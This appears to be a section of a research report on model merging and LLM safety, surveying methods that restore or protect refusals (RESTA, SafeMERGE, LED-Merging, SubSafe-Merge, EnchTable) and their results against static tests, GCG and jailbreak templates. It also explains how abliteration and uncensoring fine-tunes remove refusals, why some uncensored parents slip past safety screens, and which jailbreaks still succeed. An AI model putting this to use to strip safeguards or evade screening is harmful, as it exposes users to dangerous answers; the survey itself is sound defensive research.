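A harmful request that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested the effect of repeated attempts by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2's 7-billion-weight chat model. They used the default randomness setting of Ollama, a popular program for running models on a home computer. When they sent each request once, none of their three judging methods counted any answer as harmful. When they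 sent each request 100 times in the same words, one of the three, a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was, found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests.

More answers also give the judge more chances to make a mistake, and some answers were incoherent, so the true figure may be lower than 50%. Nguyen and colleagues did not test merges, but people who download merges often run them locally, where nothing limits how many times they can ask.

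## Can merging restore safety lost in fine-tuning?

Merging can weaken a model's refusals, but it can also restore refusals lost in fine-tuning. Merging a fine-tuned model with a safer related model restores most of the lost refusals on static tests, sometimes with almost no loss of the skill it was fine-tuned for. How well this works depends on how badly the fine-tuning damaged the model and on where the safer weights come from.

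Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even without harmful data. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four safety-trained assistants with 3 to 8 billion weights, using a single pass on each of up to five harmless datasets. The refusal rate, averaged over seven sets of harmful prompts, fell in 15 of the 16 fine-tuned models.

The fall was at most 6 points after maths training and 26 to 44 points after training on general instructions. Training on code barely changed Qwen3-4B, but it cut the share of harmful prompts that Llama-3.2-3B refused from 78% to 14%. The subject of the training data is therefore a poor guide to the damage. So is any single test, since one medical fine-tune refused 80% of HarmBench prompts but only 22% of AdvBench prompts.

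### Adding a safety vector

Most repairs by merging are versions of one formula:

> repaired weights = specialist weights + α × (safety-trained weights − base weights)

The base here is a version of the model without safety training, so the part in brackets is the task vector of safety training, which researchers call a safety vector. The coefficient α sets how much of it to add.

In the earlier three-weight example, the raw base is (1.0, 2.0, −1.0) and the safety-trained model is (1.4, 1.9, −1.0), so the safety vector is (+0.4, −0.1, 0). Suppose someone fine-tunes the safety-trained model on code and gets (1.1, 2.5, −0.8). Weight 1 has lost 0.3 of the 0.4 it gained from safety training. Adding half the safety vector (α = 0.5) gives (1.3, 2.45, −0.8), which recovers two thirds of the loss in weight 1. With α = 1, weight 1 overshoots to 1.5, and the model might start refusing harmless requests.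 The repair also lowers weight 2 slightly, which undoes a little of the coding skill.

More generally, suppose fine-tuning made the changes its maker wanted and also subtracted m times the safety vector. Then

> repaired weights = wanted weights − (m − α) × safety vector

The repair is exact when α equals m, but nobody knows m in a real model, so people choose α by testing. The damage may not lie along the safety vector at all, in which case no α repairs it. Seth and colleagues cite research that found no clean linear separation between the weight changes behind safety and those behind skill.

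#### RESTA

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) introduced the repair as RESTA in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers and subtracted the result from the original chat model. The compliant copy is about as helpful as the original, so the difference should be mostly refusal. They decided against subtracting the raw Llama 2 because that difference also includes helpfulness.

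The RESTA paper fine-tuned a chat model on five harmless datasets: general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, plus code and maths. It tested both full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and LoRA, which trains a small adapter and takes less compute. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to 550 harmful questions. The original model answered 2% of them harmfully. The LoRA models averaged 34%, which RESTA cut to 13% with α = 0.5. For the fully fine-tuned models, RESTA cut the rate from 22% to 5%.

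The 100 training questions came from the same 550, which inflates the result. But the repair also worked on three other question sets, where the LoRA models' average rate of harmful answers fell from 19% to about 6%. It helped in other languages too, though more harmful answers remained. When Bhardwaj and colleagues translated the questions, the repair cut the LoRA models' average from 54% to 27% in Vietnamese and from 55% to 38% in Chinese. The original chat model gave harmful answers to 10% of the Vietnamese questions and 15% of the Chinese ones.

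The reported drop in task performance was small. The LoRA models lost 2.4% of their task scores on average, and the fully fine-tuned models lost 0.5%. The largest drop was in coding, from 15.9% to 14.6%, or two problems out of 164.

#### When the damage is severe

Seth and colleagues tried the same formula with a different safety vector, taken from a copy of each assistant further trained on human judgements of helpful and harmless answers. The table gives average refusal rates on harmful prompts, so higher rates are safer.

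| Model and fine-tuning data | Original assistant | After fine-tuning | After adding the safety vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80% | 78% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80% | 52% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80% | 51% | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78% | 14% | 68% |

The repair recovered most of the safety lost in the three damaged models but left each short of its original. The maths model had lost almost no safety, and the repair left it 17 points above its original, though some of that gain may be refusals of harmless requests. Methods that involve more training did better on the three damaged models. Rerunning the fine-tuning with a constraint that protects safety gave refusal rates of 89% to 95%. These results come from single runs, but the gaps are large.

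A repair may also miss safety behaviour that the vector doesn't cover. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its general refusal rate fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, and repairing the weights raised it to 93.5%. On prompts that invited unlawful discrimination in lending, the original model refused 8.3%, the fine-tuned model none and the repaired model 4.2%. Those percentages fit a test of 24 prompts, so the repair may have restored only one refusal. The original model also had little fair-lending behaviour to restore.

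### Borrowing refusals from the chat model

Merging can make a specialist model safer even if it never had safety training. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) presents MergeAlign, which adds the full task vectors of a specialist and a chat model to the raw base model they share. This is the repair formula with α = 1.

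One experiment merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as the source of safety, with medical and financial specialists that other researchers had built from the base Llama-3-8B. On 3,021 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, the medical merge had an alignment score of 99.7, the same level as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, brought the same specialist to 81.5 with an adapter and 89.6 when it changed all the weights. The merge also scored higher on medical exams, with 61.3% against 59.8% and 58.6% for the preference-trained versions.

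Merging the same models by SLERP gave alignment scores about 10% lower than MergeAlign did. Thakkar and colleagues suggest this is because the two sets of weights interfere with each other. A simpler explanation is that SLERP dilutes the chat model's changes. A point halfway between the specialist and the chat model has only about half of those changes, while MergeAlign keeps them in full.

Thakkar and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen2.5's specialist coding and maths models. The coding merge became safer and kept its skill, but the maths merge got worse at both maths and safety. Using DARE to drop half of the changes in each task vector improved both but didn't solve the problem. The researchers guess that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to changes in the weights, but they didn't test this. Their only source of safety for the Llama merges was a chat model with a near-perfect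 safety score, so the results don't show how much safety a less safe chat model would pass on.

### Merging with the model from before fine-tuning

*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest method, which is to fine-tune a safety-trained model and then average the result with the original model. The fine-tuned model's share of the average is λ, as in the one-parent merges of Ma and colleagues' grid. Averaging reduces both the skill gained and the safety damage done by fine-tuning, so it helps only if it reduces the damage proportionally more than the skill, as it did in the paper's experiments. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which answered 1.2% of 330 harmful prompts from the HEx-PHI collection before any fine-tuning. Task scores run from 0 to 1, and results are averages over three fine-tuning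 runs.

| Task | Harmful answers, fine-tuned | Harmful answers, merged | Task score, original | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 14.8% | 6.4% | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 4.1% | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Coding | 11.7% | 4.3% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Tool use | 3.5% | 2.4% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The merges kept the whole gain in skill and removed between a third and nine tenths of the harmful answers. The best λ was around 0.5 to 0.6. The medical and tool-use scores measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, so they could miss a loss of quality. The coding score comes from running the code, and it didn't fall either.

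SLERP and DARE restored much less safety, and the medical merges made with them still answered 24% and 23% of the prompts harmfully. The SLERP result is odd because SLERP gives nearly the same weights as plain averaging when two models are close. Farn and colleagues chose λ by task performance, and if they did so separately for each method, the SLERP merge may have kept a larger share of the fine-tune. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also found that harmful answers rose faster with λ under SLERP and DARE than under averaging.

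Merging made one model safer than it was before fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 5.9% of the harmful prompts in HEx-PHI before medical fine-tuning, 9.8% after it, and 1.9% after merging. Diluting the effects of fine-tuning shouldn't make a model safer than the original, and Farn and colleagues don't explain the result.

### Repairing only the layers that drifted

RESTA and Farn and colleagues' recipe change every layer, including those where fine-tuning did no harm. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, try to repair only the layers that need it. They work with LoRA fine-tunes, and the method has four steps:

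1. Fine-tune a second copy of the chat model on up to 2,500 harmful prompts with safe answers. This safe copy needs to be made only once for each chat model.
2. For each layer, subtract the raw model's weights from the chat model's. The result, V, shows which directions safety training used in that layer.
3. Project the specialist's change to the layer, D, onto those directions by multiplying it by V × Vᵀ / ‖V‖, where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped and ‖V‖ is its length. Then compute the cosine between D and the projected version. A cosine near 1 means that the change lies almost entirely in the safety directions.
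4. If the cosine is below a threshold, replace the layer's change with (1 − α) × the specialist's change + α × the safe copy's change. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

Thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best, with α between 0.1 and 0.4. For the Llama models, this meant merging 28 or 29 of the 64 layers with adapters.

The test in step 4 cannot distinguish a change that strengthens safety training from one that undoes it. Reversing the sign of the specialist's change also reverses its projection, so the cosine stays the same. This may matter little for a harmless maths fine-tune, whose changes mostly lie elsewhere, but it makes the method a doubtful choice for screening an uncensored parent.

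Djuhera and colleagues compared SafeMERGE with their own reruns of RESTA and of the before-and-after merge. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful DirectHarm prompts that the model answered harmfully, then its percentage score on the GSM8K maths problems.

| Model | Original | Maths fine-tune | RESTA | Before-and-after merge | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 / 22.7 | 27.8 / 27.4 | 7.5 / 24.9 | 9.5 / 25.9 | 7.5 / 27.0 |
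| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 / 73.8 | 28.3 / 78.2 | 11.9 / 74.2 | 13.5 / 77.1 | 8.8 / 78.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2 / 58.4 | 25.3 / 70.1 | 18.8 / 60.7 | 17.4 / 69.3 | 8.2 / 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2 / 54.6 | 22.1 / 77.0 | 18.3 / 56.3 | 17.7 / 65.7 | 10.1 / 78.4 |

SafeMERGE kept the maths gain from fine-tuning on every model, and no other repair left fewer harmful answers. It also led to fewer harmful answers than a projection method. Results were similar on medical questions and three telecoms datasets.

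Part of this advantage comes from extra safety training. On three of the four models, SafeMERGE ended up safer than the original chat model, which merging alone wouldn't explain. The safe copies answered only 1% to 7% of the DirectHarm prompts harmfully, so the repair could draw on a safer model than the original. Djuhera and colleagues also used scores on the test prompts to choose the safest copy and the threshold. They checked the threshold for one model on held-out data and got about the same results.

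RESTA did far worse here than in its own paper, erasing over 90% of the maths gain on Qwen-2.5. The original harmful data wasn't available, so Djuhera and colleagues rebuilt the safety vector from other datasets, and a vector of a different size does different damage at the same α. *LSSF* (2026) offers another reason, arguing that a vector made by harmful fine-tuning mixes a safety part with a part that suppresses general ability. It adds back only the safety part. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) narrows the repair further by writing only the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights.

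The before-and-after merge also lost 11 points of skill on Qwen-2.5, more than Farn and colleagues reported. Farn and colleagues tuned λ for each task, while Djuhera and colleagues used one fixed setting. Heavy dilution can also remove more skill from a model that gained 22 points from fine-tuning.

#### TIES in a repair

Djuhera and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the layers in step 4. DARE did about as well as plain averaging. TIES did well in one case, Llama-2 with maths, where it cut harmful answers to 5.8% and the model kept nearly all its maths skill. In most other cases, TIES pushed the model back towards the original model. Qwen-2.5's maths score fell to 56.7%, and Llama-2's medical score fell to 55.2%, the same as before fine-tuning. TIES may have trimmed away much of both the specialist's update and the safe copy's.

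The researchers add that TIES sometimes increased harmfulness. It did so in six of the eight combinations of model and task when compared with plain averaging, but in only one when compared with the unrepaired fine-tune. In that case, Qwen-2 with medical data, harmful answers to HEx-PHI rose from 13.2% to 13.8%, a difference of two answers out of 330. TIES was a poor repair in this setting, but there is little evidence that it made a fine-tuned model more dangerous.

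### Mixing safety data into the training

Anyone who still controls the fine-tuning can add safety examples to the training data and skip the merge. Djuhera and colleagues also tested this approach, using 2,500 safety examples. Qwen-2.5 fine-tuned this way on maths answered 12.5% of the DirectHarm prompts harmfully and scored 77.8% on maths, close to SafeMERGE's 10.1% and 78.4%. For Llama-2 fine-tuned on maths, the two methods tied on harmful answers. Merging had a clearer lead in other comparisons, but its main attraction is that it works on a finished model, which is all most people who build merges have.

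*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison of ways to make a model helpful, honest and harmless at once. It tested three ways of mixing preference data against training-free merges of separately trained models, and scored each result by its average percentage gain over the original assistant on the three goals.

| Method | Gain, Llama-3-8B | Gain, Mistral-7B |
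|---|---|---|
| Data mix with proportions set by rule of thumb | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Best data mix, which filters out conflicting examples | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| Plain average of the models | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Best existing merging method | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| The researchers' own merging method | 15.0% | 3.4% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is a good alternative to mixing data. The best merges did better than data mixing, but the plain average, which a hobbyist would probably try first, did worse than the best data mix on both models.

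The Llama gains are also misleading about safety, because harmlessness in this study is the average of the Salad-Bench safety score and the OR-Bench score, which rises as a model stops refusing harmless questions. The researchers' own merge raised the OR-Bench score from 27 to 69, but its Salad-Bench score fell from 91.2 to 89.9. The best data mix improved both, to 50 and 92.1, so mixing data was slightly better than merging at preventing harmful answers on Llama. On Mistral, which began with weaker refusals, the merge did better than the data mix on both tests. Its Salad-Bench score was 84.3, compared with 81.9 for the data mix and 78.1 for the original model.

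### What the repairs need

All these methods require a safety-trained model with the same architecture and pretrained ancestor as the specialist, but their other requirements differ.

| Method | Other models needed | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| RESTA | The safety-trained model and a copy trained to comply | Short run on harmful data |
| MergeAlign | The raw base and its chat version | None |
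| Before-and-after merge | The safety-trained model that the specialist came from | None |
| SafeMERGE | The raw base, its chat version and a safer copy | Short run on safety data |

For the large open-weight families, the raw and chat versions are usually public. A merge with missing documentation is harder to repair, because its owner has to identify its base before subtracting anything. The repair also can't add refusals that the chat version lacks. Djuhera and colleagues warn against assuming that an instruction-tuned model is safe, and give Mistral-7B-Instruct as an example. A later version of that model was the weakest base in Ma and colleagues' static test.

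None of the four methods was tested against adaptive attacks in its original paper. Djuhera and colleagues left these attacks out deliberately because they were studying damage from harmless fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues name EnchTable, a method for transferring safety training between fine-tuned models, as the exception in this literature. When they attacked SafeMERGE themselves, GCG succeeded less often, but jailbreak templates did not, so they saw no added robustness.

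Nothing in these papers suggests that publishers of community merges use the repairs. *TRACE* (2026) calls merging a dominant approach to restoring safety after fine-tuning, but that describes research rather than community practice. Lack of code or computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle. SafeMERGE's code is public and its merging step runs without a graphics processor, and Seth and colleagues' library can patch a model's weights in under a minute. MergeAlign and the before-and-after merge are ordinary merges that anyone could build with mergekit, so some hobbyists may already have made them without thinking of safety. A model card that lists a medical fine-tune and a chat model as parents doesn't show whether the publisher wanted the chat model's refusals or just its conversational skill.

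## Can a merging method keep out unsafe behaviour?

A few merging methods can partly keep out unsafe behaviour by protecting refusals during merging. On static tests, they can make the merged model about as safe as its safest parent. The method that works on unsafe specialist models loses much of their maths skill. The method that loses no skill detects only some kinds of uncensored parent.

These methods are more selective than tuning the merge coefficients on safety data, because they restrict which weights or directions of change each parent can contribute.

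### LED-Merging: keeping the parents' changes apart

TIES selects changes by size, but Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LED-Merging* that size is a poor guide to which weights matter for refusal. (This is a different group from the Ma and colleagues who built SkillSafe-Bench.) Their method is named after its three stages: location, election and disjoint merging. It starts from the raw base and needs example questions and answers for each parent, such as maths problems for a maths model.

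1. **Location.** The program runs a parent's examples through both the parent and the base, and gives every weight in each model an importance score. The score is the average size of the weight multiplied by its gradient, which estimates how much worse the answers would get if the weight were zero.
2. **Election.** It lists the weights that rank in the top share r in both models. A weight that matters in only one of them is left off.
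3. **Disjoint merging.** It compares the parents' lists and strikes out every weight that appears on more than one. Each parent then contributes its changes only to the weights still on its own list.

The paper calls these units neurons, but the scores and lists apply to individual weights. As a formula,

> merged weights = base weights + sum of λ × (task vector × mask)

where each parent's mask is 1 for the weights left on its list and 0 everywhere else.

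The earlier three-weight example shows the drawback. The safety-trained parent changed the weights by (+0.4, −0.1, 0) and the maths parent by (−0.1, +0.6, +0.2). Suppose weights 1 and 2 make the safety list, and weights 2 and 3 make the maths list. Weight 2 is on both lists, so it returns to its raw base value. With λ = 1 the merge is (1.4, 2.0, −0.8), which keeps the safety parent's main change in full but loses the maths parent's biggest one.

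#### Results on three model families

Ma, Liu and colleagues tested the method on merges of public models with 7, 8 and 13 billion weights. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests answered harmfully, then the percentage score on GSM8K maths problems. The Llama-3 and Llama-2 merges each have three parents (assistant, maths and code), and the Mistral merges each have two (assistant and maths).

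| Model | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 21.5 / 81.1 | 54.8 / 50.2 | 28.3 / 52.2 |
| Maths parent | 42.0 / 79.0 | 46.0 / 75.4 | 45.8 / 64.2 |
| Code parent | 61.3 / not tested | none | 15.5 / not tested |
| Task arithmetic | 32.0 / 13.1 | 55.8 / 60.9 | 35.0 / 61.6 |
| TIES | 41.3 / 53.0 | 62.0 / 59.2 | 38.3 / 62.9 |
| Model Stock | 23.3 / 52.9 | broken / 35.4 | broken / 25.2 |
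| LED-Merging | 20.8 / 52.4 | 16.0 / 50.3 | 4.0 / 46.4 |

LED-Merging had the lowest rate of harmful answers in every model family. Its merged models were also safer than the assistants, by a wide margin on Mistral and Llama-2.

The maths scores are much less impressive. According to the paper's abstract, the method preserves 95% of utility, with the merge's 52.4% on GSM8K as an example. But the maths specialist scored 79.0%, so the merge kept 66% of its score, as the paper later calculates. No LED merge did meaningfully better on GSM8K than the assistant that went into it. On Mistral, the merge scored 50.3% and the assistant 50.2%, so the merge lost the specialist's whole 25-point advantage. On the harder MATH benchmark, the Mistral merge kept about a quarter of the specialist's advantage.

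Coding ability survived better, and the coding results are the best evidence that LED-Merging can keep unsafe behaviour out. The Llama-3 code parent gave harmful answers to 90% of requests on SORRY-Bench, another refusal test. When LED-Merging combined it with the assistant alone, the merged model gave harmful answers to 10% and solved 47% of a set of Python problems, compared with 34% for the code parent. But Model Stock, an averaging method that ignores safety, did nearly as well with the same two parents, at 13% and 47%, so the parents may account for most of the result. LED-Merging had a clearer advantage when the assistant was merged with the maths parent. Its merged model gave harmful answers to 21% of HarmBench requests, compared with 36% for Model Stock's.

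#### The price of the disjoint step

An experiment on the Mistral pair, in which the researchers changed one stage at a time, shows where the safety comes from.

| Version of the method | Harmful answers, HarmBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 16.0% | 50.3% |
| Importance taken from the parent only | 58.0% | 54.1% |
| Importance taken from the base only | 35.3% | 50.6% |
| No disjoint step | 63.0% | 72.9% |

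Without the disjoint step, the merge was almost as good at maths as the specialist and less safe than either parent. With it, the merge was far safer and no better at maths than the assistant. The researchers also found that the weights most important for safety overlap heavily with those most important for maths and code, especially in the attention layers. Striking out every shared weight therefore removes a lot of skill. (The formula printed for this step would strike out nothing when there are only two parents, but the result above is from a two-parent merge, so the code presumably does what the text describes.)

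The share r sets the balance between safety and ability. On Mistral, one setting reduced harmful answers to 7.8% and the maths score to 42.4%, while another raised the maths score to 53.7% and harmful answers to more than 25%. Song and Zheng list this trade-off among the known limitations of merging for alignment, and LED-Merging mostly shifts the balance rather than removing the trade-off.

It is also unclear how much of the low attack success rate comes from the merged models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers discarded the safety scores of some rival merges, which they say were high only because the models had stopped following instructions. They didn't test whether their own merges refuse harmless questions, though a merge that is much safer than both its parents but less capable should be checked for this.

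They didn't merge a parent that someone had deliberately uncensored, either. There is some reason to expect the method to help with such a parent, because the maths parent's list comes from maths questions, so changes that only make the parent more compliant might never get onto it. But if those changes are in weights that also matter for maths, they could get through. The paper's tests are all static, and the researchers warn that real use would need extra safeguards against adaptive attacks.

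### SubSafe-Merge: removing one direction of change

In August 2026 Ma and colleagues, the SkillSafe-Bench group, proposed SubSafe-Merge, which needs no example questions. It looks for the part of a parent's task vector that removes refusals and deletes that part before merging.

To find that part, it compares the safety-trained base with a public abliterated version of it. The difference between their weights should mostly affect refusal, because abliteration is meant to change little else. Each layer's weights form a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits the difference in that matrix into parts and ranks them by strength. Each part pushes the layer's output in a single direction, and the safety subspace is the set of output directions from the k strongest parts. Ma and colleagues used k = 8, but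 k = 1 repaired the Qwen merge equally well. On the five bases where they measured it, the strongest part was 69 to 96 times as strong as the next.

To check that the subspace matters, they deleted its top direction from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The success rate of static attacks rose from 20% to 64%, while the model's maths score fell only from 80% to 79%. The direction therefore accounts for much of the model's refusal behaviour but little of its maths ability.

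#### The screening score and the projection

Let U be the matrix whose columns are the k safety directions in a layer. Multiplying a change by U × Uᵀ keeps only the part of the change that lies in the safety subspace. The screening score is the share of the task vector that this part accounts for:

> score = ‖U Uᵀ × task vector‖² / ‖task vector‖²

A score of 1 means that the whole change lies in the safety subspace, and 0 means that none of it does. The merge then leaves that part out:

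> merged weights = base weights + sum of λ × (I − U Uᵀ) × f(task vector)

Here I is the identity matrix and f is the operation the merging method applies to the task vector, such as trimming in TIES. For example, suppose a layer outputs two numbers, the safety direction lies along the first, and the parent's change is (3, 4). The score is 9/25, or 0.36, and the projection leaves (0, 4).

The abliterated parents scored 0.99 on Qwen, Llama and Mistral. The maths parents scored about 0.001 on all three. Ma and colleagues' coding, medical, financial and legal fine-tunes of Qwen also scored about 0.001.

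Both scores are less informative than they look. The abliterated parent's 0.99 is partly true by construction, as the researchers say, because the same recipe produced that parent and defined the subspace. A random change would also score about 0.001, since the subspace covers only eight of the several thousand directions in a typical layer. A low score means that a parent's changes have no special relation to one known way of removing refusals, but the parent could still be unsafe.

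#### Results with a matching parent

Ma and colleagues merged an abliterated parent into each base by task arithmetic at λ = 0.6, with and without the projection. The table gives attack success rates on 400 prompts for the static test and 50 for GCG.

| Base and test | Unmerged base | Plain merge | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, static | 20% | 46% | 18% |
| Qwen, GCG | 48% | 54% | 36% |
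| Llama, static | 17% | 31% | 18% |
| Llama, GCG | 22% | 34% | 16% |
| Mistral, static | 48% | 59% | 48% |
| Mistral, GCG | 50% | 68% | 66% |

On the static test, the projection removed all or nearly all of the damage on every base. It also worked better than using less of the parent. A plain Qwen merge at λ = 0.2 still answered 26% of the prompts harmfully.

The maths scores hardly moved. Qwen stayed at 80% and Mistral at 49%, and Llama went from 69% to 71%. These scores are weak evidence of whether the method preserves a parent's skill, because an abliterated parent has no new skill to preserve. If 99.3% of a task vector's squared length lies in the subspace, the projection leaves a change about 8% as long as the original, so the merged model is almost the same as the base model. A better test would use a parent that is both a strong maths model and abliterated. The low scores of ordinary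 skills suggest that the projection would preserve the parent's maths skill, but Ma and colleagues didn't run that merge.

On Mistral the projection restored the static rate but not the resistance to GCG. The attack's success rate fell from 68% to 66%, a difference of one prompt. The weakness of Mistral's base, which Ma and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation, because the attack's success rate against the base was 50%. The gap between the projected merge and the base was only marginally significant when they compared the same prompts in both models (p = 0.07). Since the projected merge should be very close to the base, part of the gap may be noise in the attack.

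The projected Qwen and Llama merges resisted GCG better than their bases, but the apparent gain on Qwen did not hold under jailbreak templates, where the projected merge failed on 76% of requests, the same as its base.

#### Parents that pass the screen

The most serious failure involved Orion, the public Qwen model uncensored by ordinary further training. When Ma and colleagues merged it in, the static attack success rate rose from 20% to 47%. Orion's screening score was 0.001, the same as a coding model's. The projection lowered the static rate only from 47% to 45%, and the GCG rate only from 62% to 60%.

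Orion isn't a lone exception. Ma and colleagues also computed the score for the other five uncensored or abliterated Qwen models they had tested.

| Parent | Screening score | Harmful answers, unmerged |
|---|---|---|
| huihui-ai abliterated v2 (same recipe) | 0.99 | 61% |
| Josiefied abliterated v2 | 0.32 | 68% |
| nerd-uncensored v1.0 | 0.29 | 67% |
| Josiefied abliterated v1 | 0.003 | 21% |
| nerd-uncensored v1.1 | 0.002 | 42% |
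| Orion Uncensored | 0.001 | 63% |

A user who rejected every parent scoring above 0.1 would catch only three of the five that refuse less than the base. The score also doesn't show how unsafe a parent is, since Orion and the same-recipe model score differently but are about equally unsafe on their own.

The projection only partly repairs a merge with a middling score. It cut the static rate of the merge with the second Josiefied model from 62% to 42%, still twice the base's rate. It did not help the merge with the harmless Alpaca fine-tune, which had a score of 0.034 and whose rate went from 28% to 29%.

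*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) offers a likely reason. It compared the main directions in which helpful and harmful training change a model's weights, and found that they overlap strongly. It concluded that these are general learning directions, and that a filter that blocks them would suppress useful learning too. Abliteration is unusually easy to remove because it is a narrow edit to the weights. Uncensoring by training changes a model as any other fine-tuning does, which would leave no separate direction to delete.

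Testing each candidate parent model with a list of harmful requests is a better way to screen parents than the geometric score, and Ma and colleagues agree that it is more sensitive. It would have caught Orion immediately. However, the geometric score needs no prompts or judge model, and when it finds a problem, it leads directly to a repair.

#### SafeMERGE does as well

SafeMERGE, which repairs only the layers that drifted, did as well as the projection in a direct comparison. Ma and colleagues used a simplified version that cancels a layer's whole change if too much of it lies in the safety subspace. The original, by Djuhera and colleagues, blends the layer with a safer one.

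On the Qwen merge with the abliterated parent, the static attack success rate was 17% with SafeMERGE and 18% with the projection. Template attacks succeeded on 74% and 76% of requests, respectively. GCG attacks succeeded less often against SafeMERGE (24%) than against the projection (36%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Maths scores were 81% with SafeMERGE and 80% with the projection.

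The tie is unsurprising with this parent. When nearly all of a layer's change lies in the safety subspace, deleting the whole change has nearly the same effect as deleting only the part inside the subspace. SafeMERGE cancelled the same 57 of 339 layers at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so no layers were borderline in that range. The two methods would give different results on a parent with useful skills and refusal removal in the same layers, because cancelling a layer's whole change would also remove the skills.

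### Subspace masking against backdoors

*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presents Defense-Aware Merging, a method for reducing the effect of backdoors in merged models. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. The method learns two masks, one for weights where the parents' tasks interfere with each other and one for weights that seem to belong to a backdoor, and resets the marked weights to their pretrained values.

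For each task, the program searches for a small change to the images that causes errors in the merged model, and treats the weights most sensitive to that change as suspect. This doesn't require knowing the trigger.

The researchers merged six image classifiers built on CLIP, a model that links pictures and text. When two of the six had backdoors, the attack worked on 64% of triggered images in the two affected tasks, compared with 71% under the most accurate ordinary merging method. When four had backdoors, the figures were 34% and 45%. The reduction is useful, and accuracy fell by less than one point, but many attacks still succeeded.

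This work is of little use to someone merging chat models. The experiments don't include language models or refusals, and an uncensored parent model has no hidden trigger to search for because it openly complies with harmful requests.

### EnchTable: scaling a safety vector to fit

*EnchTable* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats one specialist at a time, so it is closer to RESTA than to a merge of several parents. It is relevant here because it tries to keep safety and skill from interfering with each other without requiring the user to find the right coefficient by trial and error.

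It gets its safety vector from a harmful fine-tune, as RESTA does. During that fine-tuning, on 1,000 harmful answers, the program treats the model's outputs as if they changed in exact proportion to its weights, which is meant to give a cleaner vector. It then adds the vector to each layer of the specialist:

> repaired layer = specialist's layer + α × e^(−s) × safety vector for that layer

The coefficient α scales the safety vector to a tenth of the length of the specialist's task vector. The score s measures how much the two vectors overlap in a given layer, and the method adds less of the safety vector where they overlap more.

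Both parts seem necessary. The full method cut a Llama-3 coding model's harmful answers from 80% to 3%, while its coding score fell from 67% to 63%. Without the scaling, the rate of harmful answers was 81%, and without the special training it was 64%. Another version changed only the feed-forward layers, the main component of a language model besides attention. It cut harmful answers to 2% or less on coding, maths and medical models, and lost 3 points on coding and almost nothing on the other two. The method was less effective on a specialist model built on Mistral, where harmful answers fell from 65% to 15%.

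Wu and colleagues also tried ten jailbreaks. When prompts used role play, slang or misspellings, the repaired models usually gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of them. Prompts that misrepresented the purpose of the request still succeeded 25% to 45% of the time. Nine of the ten jailbreaks are fixed one-round attacks, and the other adapts to the model over several rounds. The repaired models resisted the adaptive attack almost completely, but the scoring counted an attack as failed if the answer contained any phrase from a list. The list includes "However" and "do not", which could easily appear in a harmful answer, so the true success rate may be higher.

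The method depends on taking the safety vector from a model that refuses harmful requests well. When Wu and colleagues took it from the raw Llama-3 instead of the safety-trained assistant, the repaired coding model answered 73% of the prompts harmfully. But the repair took only 395 seconds, compared with about two and a half hours for preference training with an adapter.

### What each method needs and misses

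| Method | What it needs | What it was tested on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LED-Merging | The raw base, example questions and answers for each parent, and enough computing power for gradients | Two- and three-parent merges with 7 to 13 billion weights, static tests only | Much of the maths skill. Nobody has tested it with a deliberately uncensored parent |
| SubSafe-Merge | The safety-trained base and an abliterated version of it | One parent at a time on Qwen, Llama and Mistral, with static tests and attacks | Parents uncensored by training, some abliterated ones, and weaknesses already in the base |
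| Defense-Aware Merging | The pretrained model and unlabelled images for each task | Six image classifiers, some with backdoors | Refusals and language models. Many backdoor attacks still work |
| EnchTable | A safety-trained model of the same architecture, the specialist's starting model and 1,000 harmful answers | One specialist at a time, 7 to 8 billion weights, with static tests and ten jailbreaks | Merges of several parents, larger models, and any case without a strongly safe source model |

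## Are the merges at the top of leaderboards tested for safety?

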